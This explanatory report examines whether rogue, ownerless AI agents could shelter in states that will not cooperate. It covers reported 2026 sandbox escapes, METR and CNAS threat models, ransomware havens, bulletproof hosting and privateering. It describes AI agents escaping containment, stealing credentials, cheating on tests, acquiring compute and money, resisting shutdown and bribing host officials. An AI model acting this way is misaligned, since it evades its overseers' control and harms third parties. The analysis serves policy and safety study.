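# Could Rogue AI Take Refuge in Countries That Will Not Cooperate?

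## What is a rogue AI agent, and what could a country shelter it from?

A rogue AI agent is an AI system that acts on its own in ways its developer or operator did not authorise and would stop if they could. An "agent" is a program built around an AI model that, besides answering questions, takes actions such as running code, logging into accounts, sending messages or spending money, often over many steps and with little supervision. In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that agents had broken out of their test environments and attacked outside systems. In the best-documented case, the company could still have switched the agents off, but researchers have since paid more attention to the case in which nobody can.

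Part of that problem is geographical. Many people who attack computers abroad live in states that will not arrest or extradite them, as ransomware groups in Russia do. Such a state is a haven, meaning a territory where the authorities do not stop an actor whom other states want stopped. An AI agent also has a location, because it runs on computers in some country, and that country's authorities may or may not act against it. No rogue AI agent is publicly known to have found a haven. What researchers know about havens comes from human criminals, so applying it to AI agents is inference.

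### Weights, hardware and ownership

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called its weights. The file does nothing by itself, but anyone who has it and enough hardware can run the model. The most capable models need specialised chips, a lot of memory and a steady supply of electricity, together called compute.

An agent can therefore do damage in one place while it runs in another. This happened in the incident that drew the most attention in 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing exploited vulnerabilities in the company's internal test environment to reach the open internet, then used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to *on the loose*, by the policy writer Dean Ball in Hyperdimensional, no human knew of this or approved it. But the agents' weights stayed on OpenAI's machines throughout. The agents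 did not copy them or try to get other computers to run on, so someone at OpenAI could, as a last resort, have unplugged the machines.

An ownerless agent is a rogue agent for which that last resort is missing. It runs on computers its developer does not control, and it answers to no person or company. Some authors write "sovereign" or "self-sovereign" instead. Ball takes the second word from the computer scientist Dawn Song and her co-authors, who name four characteristics of such a system:

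- operational independence, meaning that it decides what to do;
- resource autonomy, meaning that it finds and pays for its own compute;
- distributed presence, meaning that it can move its weights and the code that runs them from one infrastructure provider to another;
- adaptive capability, meaning that it changes its behaviour and makes new tools as circumstances change.

Ball distinguishes "self-sovereign" agents from "rogue" ones. He thinks some self-sovereign agents might do lawful and useful work, and that a total ban would push them towards crime. That dispute concerns policy towards agents in general, while the question of havens arises only for agents that some state is trying to stop.

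An agent could become ownerless in several ways. It might escape during training or testing, or from the environment where a customer had deployed it. People might also release it on purpose. Ball reports meeting people, some with considerable resources, who say they intend to do so, either as a kind of performance art or because they believe computation cannot be unsafe. Where a developer has already published a model's weights, no escape is necessary, since anyone can download them and leave an agent running.

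In an in-between arrangement, the program that steers an agent may run on a rented server in one country and send each question over the internet to a commercial model in another. Even if the agent looks independent, the company that runs the model can close the account, so a haven for the steering program would not help it much. To be out of the developer's reach, an agent needs the model's weights on hardware that the developer cannot switch off.

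### How the worry took shape

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do without human help, set out the best-known account of how ownerless agents might spread in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published in November 2024. A threat model is a chain of steps that must all happen before harm follows. METR's runs roughly like this:

1. People lose control of a capable model's weights. A thief may take them, a developer may publish them, or an agent may copy them out.
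2. Agents running on those weights earn or steal money and spend it on compute, which runs further copies.
3. The growing population arranges itself so that the authorities cannot easily find all of it or shut it down, for example in small, concealed clusters of chips.
4. The population becomes large enough to do serious harm.

METR saw no decisive barrier to large-scale growth, but it was arguing about what is plausible and had no actual population of agents to study.

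In *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, Anthony Aguirre described how an AI agent could move to outside hardware. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies. An agent that bends rules to finish a task could contact a cloud provider and arrange to run there. Nobody could then unplug it, Aguirre said, because it would be paying for its own service or because the people paying would not know it was there. From there it might hack more hardware or obtain money such as Bitcoin.

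Ball expects some agents to take piecework on platforms such as Upwork, but so many would compete for it that its price would fall to about the cost of running them. Crime pays better, at least sometimes, and Ball guesses that many agents would turn to ordinary digital theft and to searching leaked data for secrets they could use to pressure people. He is unsure how many agents would operate independently, and there may be few if doing so is not very profitable.

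An agent can do all of this without having feelings or a will to live. An agent with a long task may keep hold of its compute, money and passwords because losing them would leave the task unfinished. Training can also encourage this behaviour. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses a 2026 METR report on "rogue deployments", in which agents run without permission on the developer's own machines. It traces the motive to companies rewarding models in training for being very aggressive about solving problems, or about convincing people that they have solved them. METR observed that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tests. More compute helps with almost any hard problem, so an agent trained this way has a reason to take it.

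In METR's third step, agents survive by hiding. In a haven, they could survive even after being discovered. A cluster that everyone knows about can keep running if the authorities in the country where it is located do not act.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, took the subject further in the autumn of 2026 with CNAS's *Sovereign Agents*, by Ben Hayum with Janet Egan and Caleb Withers. Its subtitle is "The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control". According to Hermes (2026), in *Guilty On Two Counts*, a blog post by an AI agent that summarises the report, Hayum and his co-authors separate persistent agents from sovereign ones. A persistent agent operates outside human control but pursues a fixed goal that has an end. A sovereign agent operates outside human control and pursues its own survival indefinitely. The report lists seven capabilities:

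- sustaining hosting, that is, keeping its own model and compute running;
- evolving directives, that is, changing its own goals;
- acquiring resources;
- growing a distributed population;
- coordinating agents;
- resisting shutdown;
- improving itself.

An agent with the first two has what CNAS calls minimal sovereignty. The other five make up expanded sovereignty.

A host state, meaning the state where the agent's computers are located, could make some of these much easier. It could do most of the work of sustaining hosting, and if it refused to act against the agent, the agent would not have to resist shutdown itself. An agent that could not evade a competent police force might therefore last for years where no police are looking for it. But changing goals and coordinating copies depend on the agent, and a friendly state could help little with them beyond providing compute.

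The CNAS distinction is also independent of the one between agents on and off their developer's machines. CNAS sorts agents by how long their goals last, whereas a haven protects the hardware they run on. CNAS would call an agent with a narrow, finite goal, such as stealing from one bank, merely persistent. But if that agent ran on servers in a country that refused to act against them, other states would find it as hard to stop as a sovereign one, at least until it finished.

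### The evidence at the end of 2026

By early September, Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) counted three major incidents in which agents had escaped their "sandboxes", the sealed-off software environments in which developers test them. According to Hermes's account of the CNAS report, which lists more incidents, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed that agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests and attacked real systems. The report also lists comparable attacks reported by the UK's AI Security Institute, and reported escapes at the Chinese developers Moonshot and Alibaba. In a separate case described by ABC News, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used a public wiki as a message board.

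Commentators disagree about how much these incidents reveal about the agents themselves. Techdirt calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures the issues that matter. Vishal Misra, a computing professor at Columbia University, told the Associated Press that the agents did "exactly what they were trained to do" and that sandbox security was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne, who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on frontier risks, called the Hugging Face break-in an example of negligence. *Out of Bounds* (Mehta, 2026), a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, also finds deep flaws in the leading laboratories' security practices and in the rules governing them.

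The sceptics are right that the agents in the cases they discuss were pursuing goals that people had set, but the definition of a rogue agent used here does not depend on motive. An agent that breaks into a stranger's servers to complete an assigned task is still doing something its developer did not authorise and would have stopped. And if weak security explains part of what happened, the same agents would find plenty of weak security elsewhere on the internet.

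The incidents did not involve loss of control, the step that matters most for havens. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (February 2026) defines this as a hypothetical state in which the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse unwanted outcomes. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI failed to prevent the break-in but could still constrain the agents once it knew. According to Hermes's account, CNAS also classes the summer's episodes as persistent but not sovereign.

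In staged laboratory experiments, models have copied their own weights and started the copy running on machines that researchers had set up for the purpose. It is much harder for a copy to pay its own expenses for months while people try to remove it, and no published incident shows one doing so.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, published in February by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. Part of that assessment became outdated over the summer, when agents escaped, stole credentials and entered real systems without a human directing them. The rest still holds, since nobody has observed an agent that sustains itself. Opinion has nonetheless shifted toward expecting one soon. CNAS writes that "If sovereign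 agents are not already possible, they will be soon." Ball thinks that today's leading systems may well have the capabilities already. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned in a September essay that a swarm of agents able to take over the entire internet could be six to twelve months away, and that a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, could cause billions of dollars in damage. Other experts told the Associated Press that a takeover was far-fetched because the internet is so divided. Finding a haven would require less, since an agent could settle in one country without taking over anything.

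In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Verma (2026) argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with the capabilities of AI systems. The lack of any known ownerless agent is therefore weaker evidence that none exists than it would be if someone could look everywhere.

### Three kinds of haven

Havens differ in why the authorities fail to act, and other states need different remedies for each.

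The first kind is a state that is unable to act. Its police may lack the skills to trace a server, its courts may not function, or it may not govern the area where the machines are. Such an area may be an enclave, which is inside the state's borders but controlled in practice by a militia or criminal group. Such a government may want the agent gone, in which case training, equipment or outside help could be enough for it to act.

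Another kind of state, a non-cooperating state, could send officers to the data centre but chooses not to. It does not answer requests for mutual legal assistance, the formal procedure for asking a foreign government to gather evidence or seize property. Its reasons may have nothing to do with AI. It may be on bad terms with the requesting state or earn money from the data centre. It may also doubt a foreign claim that a certain building contains a dangerous machine, since such claims are hard to check.

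A sponsor goes further and helps the agent. It might provide chips, electricity, false company papers or a list of targets in return for money, intelligence or damage to a rival. International lawyers and security analysts use the word "proxy" for a non-state actor that a state uses, helps or knowingly leaves free to act against others, and an agent could in principle fill that role. The incentive to have such tools already exists. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, covers systems that could run complex cyberattacks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight. It predicts that these capabilities will spread to criminal groups and less-resourced states, and it lists sustained loss of control over rogue versions as a tail risk.

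State sponsorship blurs these definitions, however. If a state's officers can direct the agent and switch it off, it is no longer ownerless but that state's weapon, even if the model was built by a foreign company that objects. A state that sponsored a truly ownerless agent would be supporting something it could not command, which is stranger and riskier.

A country whose authorities do not know that an agent is there belongs to none of the three. The agent is hiding, which lasts until somebody finds it and the host state has to decide what to do.

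### What a haven can supply

In a country that cooperates, people have several ways to stop an agent that has left its developer's machines. The cloud provider can close the account. Police can seize the computers. Network operators can cut the connection, banks and currency exchanges can freeze the funds, and prosecutors can charge whoever is helping. A haven shields the agent from these measures inside its borders, but the agent's servers, money and helpers abroad remain exposed.

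*Hardware safe from seizure* is the most valuable thing a haven can offer an agent. A human fugitive needs a room and food, but an agent needs chips, power and cooling. Ball stresses in Hyperdimensional that large AI models are unusual among software because every hour of running them costs significant money, and he regards this as the only intrinsic limit on how far agents could multiply. The hardware is also hard to hide, because large numbers of chips draw a lot of electricity and give off heat. Unlike a fugitive, an agent can keep copies of its weights in many places, so it may survive the loss of a data centre. But a stored copy can't act until it finds new compute, so a haven protects the agent's ability to keep working.

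*Network access.* Unlike a human fugitive, who can live for years without the internet, a rogue agent needs it to earn money, launch attacks or send copies of itself elsewhere. Without a connection, it could only keep running for as long as somebody paid for the electricity. A country sheltering the agent must therefore keep a link to the outside world, and other states have some influence over that link.

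*Ways to turn money into services.* An agent can hold cryptocurrency, since that takes only a secret key. Spending it on chips, rent and electricity is harder, because sellers may want a name, a bank account or a signature. Ball proposes making this harder still by banning anonymous cloud accounts with large amounts of compute, giving agents persistent identifiers, and blacklisting agents that commit crimes and freezing their assets. A country whose cloud firms and exchanges don't check customers' identities would leave a gap in any such system. Human criminals face similar checks, but they can still use cash and deal face to face.

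*People who act for the agent.* Someone has to replace failed chips, sign the lease and talk to the electricity company. Human fugitives also rely on helpers, but in an emergency they can do physical tasks themselves. An agent without robots cannot, so it must pay people, deceive them or attract volunteers. This need ties the agent to a particular place and its police more closely than its other needs do.

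In one respect, though, an agent needs less from a haven than a human criminal does. Much of what a haven gives a human criminal is protection from arrest, prison and extradition, and an agent has no body to arrest. It also does not need a passport or medical care, and it cannot be arrested while travelling abroad, as a human fugitive can. A foreign court cannot expect the threat of prison to deter an agent, though that threat may well deter the people who help it.

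Some of this protection might also come from technology. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026), a paper that shares its title with the CNAS report, uses the term "agentic sovereignty" for an agent's capacity to persist, act and control resources in a way that outsiders cannot override. In the paper's account, the agent gets this capacity from the infrastructure it runs on. It holds the cryptographic keys to its own funds, and its program runs on a decentralised network that no single company operates. This design prevents outsiders from intervening, much as an unwilling state does when it refuses a request. Each computer in the network is still in some country, but an agent spread over enough of them might not need a haven at all. That depends largely on how much compute each machine can offer.

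## How do ransomware groups survive in countries that tolerate them?

Ransomware groups are the best-documented example of computer criminals who live in a haven. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that they can't be used until the victim pays for a key. Many groups also copy the files first and threaten to publish them. Usually a core team writes the software and runs the payment site, while freelance hackers called affiliates break into companies, deploy the software and share the ransom. Many core teams work from Russia, whose constitution forbids extraditing Russian citizens. Russian police could still arrest the team members at home, but mostly do not. Analysts attribute this to a tolerance bargain, an unwritten arrangement in which a state leaves criminals alone as long as they spare domestic targets and either make themselves useful or pay.

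### What the criminals owe

The threat-intelligence company Recorded Future has published a series of reports on the relationship between Russian officials and cybercriminals. *Dark Covenant* (September 2021) described "spoken and unspoken agreements" between them. Some officials worked with criminals directly, some had looser links, and some simply failed to punish them. *Dark Covenant 2.0* covered the relationship during the war against Ukraine, when some groups openly pledged allegiance to the Kremlin. The latest report, *Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025), describes a "managed market" in which protection depends on how useful a criminal is to the state, and no longer treats Russia as a blanket safe haven.

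A ransomware group's first obligation is to avoid targets in Russia and the Commonwealth of Independent States, a bloc of former Soviet republics. Since May 2024, Recorded Future has also seen ransomware operators forbid attacks on the BRICS countries, which include China, India and Brazil. The company thinks a group that attacks a friendly state could lose its protection at home. Some groups ignore the ban. In 2024, criminals listed 100 Indian victims on their extortion sites, more than for any other country in Asia.

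Groups also do favours for the security services. The best evidence comes from a leak at Conti, a large ransomware group. In late February 2022, an anonymous Ukrainian researcher who had infiltrated Conti published about 60,000 of its chat messages and files. *Leaked ransomware documents show Conti helping Putin from the shadows* (2022), a summary of WIRED's review of the leak, describes likely but perhaps tenuous connections between Conti and the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. Rapid7 (2022), a security company, highlighted a conversation from 9 April 2021 in which Conti members discussed the FSB's interest in files that Bellingcat, an investigative journalism group, held on the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Rapid7 also read the exchange as a sign that the FSB provided some of Conti's funding.

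After the leak, Bellingcat's director, Christo Grozev, gave a second account that fits this conversation. He wrote that someone had warned Bellingcat about a cybercrime group that had hacked one of its contributors on the FSB's orders. But The Intercept (2022), which reported Grozev's statement, concluded from the same chats that Conti was an independent criminal business with no formal ties to the government. Other leaked chats show a member called "Professor" giving a list to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and dealing with foreign-intelligence officers who wanted material on COVID-19. Recorded Future calls this evidence anecdotal. It shows intelligence agencies making occasional requests to a gang that otherwise chose its own victims.

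Evil Corp, a Moscow group that extorted about $300 million, was much closer to the state. According to *Evil Corp* (2024), a paper by the UK's National Crime Agency (NCA), Russian intelligence services ordered the group to carry out attacks and espionage against NATO allies before 2019. Its leader, Maksim Yakubets, ran it with his father, brother and cousins. His father-in-law, Eduard Benderskiy, was a former senior FSB officer. After the United States sanctioned and indicted members in December 2019, Benderskiy gave the senior ones security and ensured that Russian authorities did not pursue them. The news site The Record reports in *Eduard Benderskiy* that Western officials called this an exception, so Evil Corp had the closest known relationship between a ransomware group and the Russian state.

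Payments are harder to trace than favours, because neither side keeps records that outsiders can see. Recorded Future thinks Russian cybercriminals most likely pay security services for protection. "Professor" described his foreign-intelligence contacts as "paying", which could mean that he bribed them or that he worked as their informant. In one bribery case that reached the courts, the Russian government seized $10 million in Bitcoin in January 2025 from a former member of the Investigative Committee, a federal agency that handles serious crime. The case was connected to the leaders of Infraud, a criminal forum.

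### Whom Russia arrests

Russia does sometimes arrest cybercriminals. In early 2022 it detained 14 suspected members of REvil, a group that had attacked thousands of companies through the software firm Kaseya, in raids across the country. The raids followed a call in which President Biden urged President Putin to act. Weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and the case largely dropped out of the news.

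Only eight of the 14 reached court, according to The Record's *Russia releases REvil members after convictions for payment card fraud* (2025). In October 2024 a military court sentenced four of them to between four and a half and six years, according to The Record's *Four REvil members sentenced to more than four years in prison*. In June 2025 another court gave each of the other four a five-year sentence but released them at once because they had already spent so long in custody. It also confiscated two BMWs, a Mercedes and over a million dollars in cash from two of them. The charges in the second case covered stolen payment cards, mostly American, but not the ransomware attacks.

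Four of the eight REvil defendants were sentenced to serve time in prison, and the other four spent more than three years in custody. These were serious punishments, though lighter than an American court might have imposed. Recorded Future writes that the defendants got suspended sentences and treats this as proof of leniency, but court reports contradict its account, as does its own timeline, which records time served.

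Several cases together are better evidence for the bargain than REvil alone. In September 2024 American and European authorities seized the infrastructure of Cryptex and two other money-laundering services that Sergei Ivanov ran. About a week later Russia's Investigative Committee announced nearly 100 arrests and the seizure of $16 million in roubles. Recorded Future's analysts doubt that anyone could prepare such an operation in a week. Ivanov had laundered money but provided little intelligence, and the analysts infer that Russian authorities had been watching him for some time and acted once foreign pressure made him a liability.

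German police named Vitalii Kovalev as the leader of Trickbot and Conti, and he is on the EU's most-wanted list, but Recorded Future has seen no Russian action against him. A developer of another criminal tool claimed in a leaked chat that Kovalev had links to the FSB.

These cases have other possible explanations. Rival agencies may protect different people, and Conti members thought that the intelligence services were neutral or sympathetic while the police sided with the Americans. An analyst who already believes in the bargain can fit almost any arrest into it. Recorded Future acknowledges part of this problem by describing such events as indicators rather than proof.

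### Bulletproof hosting

A ransomware group needs servers as well as protection from arrest. It uses them to control its malware, negotiate with victims and publish stolen files. An ordinary hosting company would shut them down after a few complaints, so ransomware groups use "bulletproof" hosts, which sell server space and ignore complaints. The Russian Business Network made this kind of hosting famous in the mid-2000s.

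According to Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026), bulletproof hosting providers used to keep their own machines in countries with weak laws. Now they mostly rent cheap virtual servers from legitimate cloud companies, often through layers of resellers, and move customers to new internet addresses when someone blocks the old ones. The machines can therefore be almost anywhere, including countries that cooperate with foreign police, as long as the people who run the business are safe. For an AI agent with no owner, the safety of the hardware would matter most.

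From 2025 Western governments went after these companies directly. eSecurity Planet's *Allies Sanction Russian Network Behind Major Cyberattacks* (2025) counts three major international actions that year, against the Russian hosts Zservers, Aeza and Media Land. The main steps since then were:

- In July 2025 the United States sanctioned Aeza, which had hosted ransomware, password-stealing software and a drug market. Britain followed in September.
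- In November 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Media Land, whose customers included the ransomware groups LockBit and Black Basta. American and British officials also sanctioned Hypercore, which The Record describes as a front company for Aeza.
- In July 2026 the EU and Britain announced sanctions of their own, with Media Land and developers of the Trickbot and Conti malware among the targets, as Koroleva (2026), in *Spies, Malware, and Blackouts*, reported.
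- The same month American prosecutors unsealed an indictment of Media Land, its sister company ML.Cloud and three Russians. U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Russian Nationals and Two Companies Indicted for International Cybercrimes* puts the victims' losses at more than $62 million.
- Also in July 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned First VPN Service, which hid ransomware groups' locations, and a man who sold tools for disguising malware. European police had already taken down the VPN's servers in May, according to SC Media's *U.S. sanctions VPN provider and cryptor seller for aiding ransomware gangs* (2026).

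The U.S. Department of Justice also announced a reward of up to $10 million for information on links between Media Land and foreign governments. American officials evidently suspect such links and want better evidence.

The hosting companies adapted to the American sanctions. Aeza, for example, moved part of its network to a Serbian provider and to Hypercore in Britain, while still taking payments through Russian financial systems. Russian authorities had already arrested its chief executive in April 2025, but over the drug market, which served Russian customers. They arrested him even though, according to Recorded Future, Aeza had also hosted infrastructure for a pro-Kremlin disinformation campaign.

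Media Land's director, Alexander Volosovik, had sold bulletproof hosting for years, and Intel 471 had known his real name since 2017. In April 2026 his service went down for days. A court record from that month shows that he was appealing against house arrest in Moscow on charges related to payment fraud. It is unknown whether the foreign sanctions led to the case against him. His customers moved to newer hosts.

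### What pressure from abroad has achieved

Sanctions freeze a target's assets within the sanctioning country's reach and forbid people there to deal with it. Many victims can therefore no longer legally pay a sanctioned ransomware group. After Evil Corp was sanctioned in December 2019, it abandoned its main malware, used a series of new ransomware strains to hide its involvement, and lost partners to mistrust. The National Crime Agency says the harm it attributes to the group has fallen significantly since. But one of the new strains brought in $40 million from a single victim, the largest ransom on record at the time, and members kept working inside Russia.

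Figures for the whole ransomware trade come mainly from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency. It found that ransom payments fell about 29%, from $1.25 billion in 2023 to $892 million in 2024. Two of the biggest groups had collapsed early in 2024, but the police deserve only part of the credit. An international police operation disrupted LockBit, while the leaders of ALPHV ran off with their affiliates' money.

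Chainalysis has traced about $820 million in ransomware payments for 2025. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports that the company expects the total to reach $900 million as it identifies more payments, which would erase the apparent 8% fall from 2024. The share of victims who paid dropped to 28%, a record low. It had been 63.8% in 2024 and 78.9% in 2022, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. But the median payment rose by 368%, to nearly $60,000.

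Meanwhile, the number of attacks that groups claim grew by 50% in 2025 and has kept growing. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counts 6,256 victims listed on criminals' sites between January and June 2026, up 32%. These counts are less reliable than the payment figures because they depend on what criminals choose to post. When a group calling itself Babuk 2.0 appeared in January 2025, researchers at the security firm GuidePoint found that other groups had already listed 56 of its first 64 claimed victims. Inflated counts would also make the share of victims who pay look lower than it is.

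Takedowns do not seem to reduce the number of people working in ransomware by much. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* describes affiliates moving after a police operation to groups that escaped it. The number of active groups fell from 85 in late 2025 to 71 in early 2026, while the ten largest increased their share of victims from 57% to 71%.

Police can do more against members who live outside the haven. CyberScoop reported that Ukrainian and German officials raided the homes of two alleged Black Basta hackers in Ukraine and effectively halted the pair's operations. By then, the group had claimed no new attacks for at least six months, though a leak of its internal chats may have damaged it as much as the police did.

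Foreign pressure has made the ransomware business harder without ending Russian protection. Most of the change has been among victims, fewer of whom now pay, and in the services that support the groups. The groups' core members still mostly avoid prison as long as they stay in Russia.

### The bargain as an inequality

A simple model of the host's choice is that it tolerates a group while

**I + B + R + S > D + F + L**

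where

- **I** is the value of the intelligence the group passes on;
- **B** is the bribes and other money that reach officials;
- **R** is the harm the group does to the state's rivals, counted as a benefit;
- **S** is what the state saves by not investigating, arresting and trying anyone;
- **D** is the harm to the state's own people and allies;
- **F** is the expected cost of foreign penalties, meaning their size multiplied by their probability;
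- **L** is the expected cost of losing control of the group.

Nobody has measured these quantities for Russia, so the model can explain why a decision changed but cannot predict decisions precisely. It also treats the state as a single decision-maker, although one official profits from a bribe while another is held responsible for the sanctions.

Even so, it makes sense of the cases. Ivanov's laundering services had a low *I*, and Western action raised *F*. Aeza's drug market raised *D*, which explains how a hosting company could be useful to the Kremlin and still lose its chief executive. For REvil, *F* probably rose after Biden's call and fell once the invasion had ruined relations with Washington. Kovalev's alleged FSB links imply a high *I*. Refusing to pay ransoms lowers *B*, so it can weaken a group's protection as well as its income.

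### What changes when an agent takes the gang's place

Applying the model to an ownerless agent is inference from the human cases.

Paying is the easiest part for a rogue AI. An agent that controls cryptocurrency could send money to an official as readily as a gang can, and it could also pay rent and electricity bills, which would look like ordinary business income to the recipients. It wouldn't need to buy houses or sports cars, but it would have to keep paying for compute, while ransomware costs little to run once written. An agent with the same income as a gang might therefore have less left over for bribes.

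A rogue AI could also collect intelligence and hurt the host country's rivals. An AI that breaks into foreign companies for money would come across files that a security service wants, much as Conti did, and could search them faster. It is less clear whether the service would trust the results. An officer can question a human source, check the story with relatives and threaten prosecution if it turns out to be false, but with an AI, the officer could only check the files.

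The saving on police work is probably smaller. The REvil case took more than three years from the first arrests to the last verdicts. Stopping an agent in a data centre the authorities had already identified might take an afternoon and would not require a trial. If the agent is hidden among thousands of ordinary customers, finding it could take as much work as investigating a gang, and *S* would be similar.

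Like ransomware groups, an AI agent could follow a rule against attacking targets in its host country. It can look up where a company is based before attacking, and might follow the rule more consistently than ransomware affiliates do. But it might also treat the rule as one more obstacle to get around. After the Hugging Face break-in, a host country could not assume that a system that behaved similarly would leave its own banks alone.

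Foreign penalties would work differently, because other governments would have to aim them at the data centre's owners, the officials who protect it or the state itself. They might also push harder than they have over ransomware if they feared that the agent would copy itself beyond anyone's control. Both changes raise *F* for the host. They also give the host bargaining leverage, since it could wait until foreign governments badly wanted the agent gone and then switch it off in return for a concession. Russia has treated human hackers as assets in this way. It recovered Roman Seleznev and Vladislav Klyushin, who were serving sentences in the United States, in a prisoner exchange in August 2024.

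Ransomware gangs and AI agents differ most in *L*, the risk of losing control. A Russian gang leader lives in Moscow, probably has a family there and owns things that the state can take. Yakubets employed several relatives, and the REvil court took the defendants' cars. Such a man knows that the FSB can arrest him if he cheats it. The FSB cannot arrest an AI agent, and a court could confiscate the agent's money only if it obtained the keys or if an exchange held the funds.

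A host government has less reason to trust a rogue AI agent's promises than a ransomware gang's. The agent may promise to attack only foreigners, but the host cannot enforce that promise by threatening prison. The agent may also change its goals later, and the official who made the deal would have no easy way to notice. If one copy of the agent agrees to spare the host's hospitals, copies running in other countries may not honor the agreement. Gangs have a milder version of this problem when affiliates ignore the rules, but a core team can expel an affiliate, and the police can pressure the core team. Copies of one model may behave more alike than a gang's affiliates do, but the host has no way to be sure of it.

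A good reply to this argument is that the agent's electricity and chips are on the host's territory, so the host can threaten to cut them off. In some ways this is a better threat than prison, because officials can carry it out in minutes and by degrees, switching off a tenth of the machines as a warning. An agent with unfinished work would have a reason to give in. Officials could also threaten the people who maintain the machines. In practice they might deal only with those people, as they do with bulletproof hosts.

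A host government's threat to shut down an AI agent is strong only while most of what the agent needs stays inside the country. Aeza moved part of its network abroad when its position at home became uncertain, and an agent with money could do the same. Each working copy abroad leaves the host with less to take away. To carry out the threat, officials also have to know which machines to switch off, and they would lose the agent's payments and intelligence. An agent might count on that loss to deter them.

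Suppose, using invented numbers, that a ransomware gang is worth $75 million a year to its host: $30 million in intelligence, $20 million in bribes, $20 million in harm to rivals and $5 million in saved police work. The gang also does $10 million of harm at home. There is a 20% chance of foreign penalties costing $200 million, so the expected cost of penalties, *F*, is $40 million. There is also a 1% chance that the gang turns on the host and does $1 billion of damage, so the expected cost of that, *L*, is $10 million. The host tolerates the gang because the costs total $60 million, which is less than the $75 million it gains.

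In the same example with an ownerless agent instead of a gang, only the last probability changes, from 1% to 3%, because the host cannot arrest the agent. *L* rises to 30 and the total cost to 80, which is more than 75, so the host shuts the agent down. If officials believe that their control of the power supply lowers the probability to 2%, the total cost falls to 70 and they let the agent stay. The threshold is 2.5%. Officials would have no record of earlier agents to help them tell a 2% risk from a 3% one, so two governments with identical interests could easily decide differently.

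## What happened when states licensed privateers and hired hackers?

A privateer was a privately owned ship with a government licence to attack enemy trade in wartime and keep a share of what it captured. A pirate did much the same without a licence. European governments used privateers from the thirteenth century to the nineteenth because they cost little. Governments developed a system of licences, deposits and courts to control crews who were armed, far away and mostly interested in money. Scholars have compared privateers with hackers who work for states. In August 2026, the American government announced a programme to let private companies hack foreign criminals on its behalf.

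### How the licence worked

A privateer's licence was called a letter of marque. *Cybersecurity and the Age of Privateering* (Egloff, 2015) dates the first English letters to 1243, when Henry III let shipowners attack his enemies in return for half the profits. In peacetime, a merchant robbed by a French ship could get a letter allowing him to attack any French ship until he had recovered his loss.

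American privateering peaked in the War of 1812 against Britain, when the US Navy had only eight seaworthy ships. *Privateers! Their History and Future* (Tabarrok and Nowrasteh, 2015) describes the *Comet*, a privateer owned by a group of Baltimore investors. It received its licence, called a letter of marque, 11 days after Congress declared war, and it captured its first ship within a month. The letter meant that if the British caught the crew, they were prisoners of war and not criminals, as pirates were. Courts throughout the world recognised these letters.

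Before sailing, the owners had to post a bond, a sum they would lose if the ship broke the rules. It was $5,000 for a crew of fewer than 150 and $10,000 for a larger one. Each bond needed at least two guarantors with no money in the ship. A court could also sell the ship itself, which typically cost about $25,000 to fit out, to pay damages. An owner who cared only about money would therefore break the rules when

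**G > p × (B + K)**

where *G* is the gain from an illegal capture, *p* the chance that a court punishes it, *B* the bond and *K* the value of the ship. If a small privateer had a one-in-three chance of being punished, it would have paid to break the rules for anything over $10,000. The chance is invented, but the other figures are Tabarrok and Nowrasteh's.

A captured ship, called a prize, went to a friendly port with some of the privateer's men aboard. Nobody could legally touch the cargo until a prize court had read the ship's papers and questioned its crew. If the ship belonged to the enemy, the court ordered an auction. If the capture was unreasonable, the court could make the privateer's owners pay compensation. American judges rejected the first two prizes of 1812 because their skippers had not had a chance to learn of the war. The court had this power because a privateer could not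 lawfully sell a ship or its cargo without a ruling, so he had to come back and account for what he had done before he could get paid.

Taxes, duties and auction costs typically took half of a prize's value. Contracts divided the rest, usually giving half the shares to the owners and half to the captain and crew. On the *Comet*, the captain held 16 shares and an ordinary seaman held two. One prize, the *Hopewell*, earned each ordinary seaman $210.78, about seven months' pay.

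Crews earned a share of what they captured, which made them keen, but mainly for profitable captures. A privateer far from port could ransom a captured ship back to its captain. The *Comet*'s captain did this at least four times, for $5,000 each. Ransoming suited both captains, but it left the ship and its sailors available to the enemy.

### Why governments gave it up

Privateers were hardest to control when a war ended, because they still had ships, weapons and experienced crews but no lawful targets. Egloff writes that navies absorbed some of them and others became pirates. His best-known example of a privateer who would not stop is Sir Walter Raleigh, who kept looting after James I made peace with Spain. The king eventually had him executed.

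Even in wartime, governments had little precise control over privateers. In 1758 Britain encouraged them to attack neutral ships, mainly Dutch, that carried French colonial goods. So many people responded that Lloyd's, the insurance market, complained, and the government had to set a minimum size for privateering vessels.

English pirates also attacked the ships of Indian rulers, who complained to the East India Company. The company asked the Royal Navy for help, but at first this only drove the pirates to the Bahamas. Britain eventually offered pirates incentives to stop, reformed colonial law to close the markets for stolen goods, and sent warships to destroy the pirates' bases.

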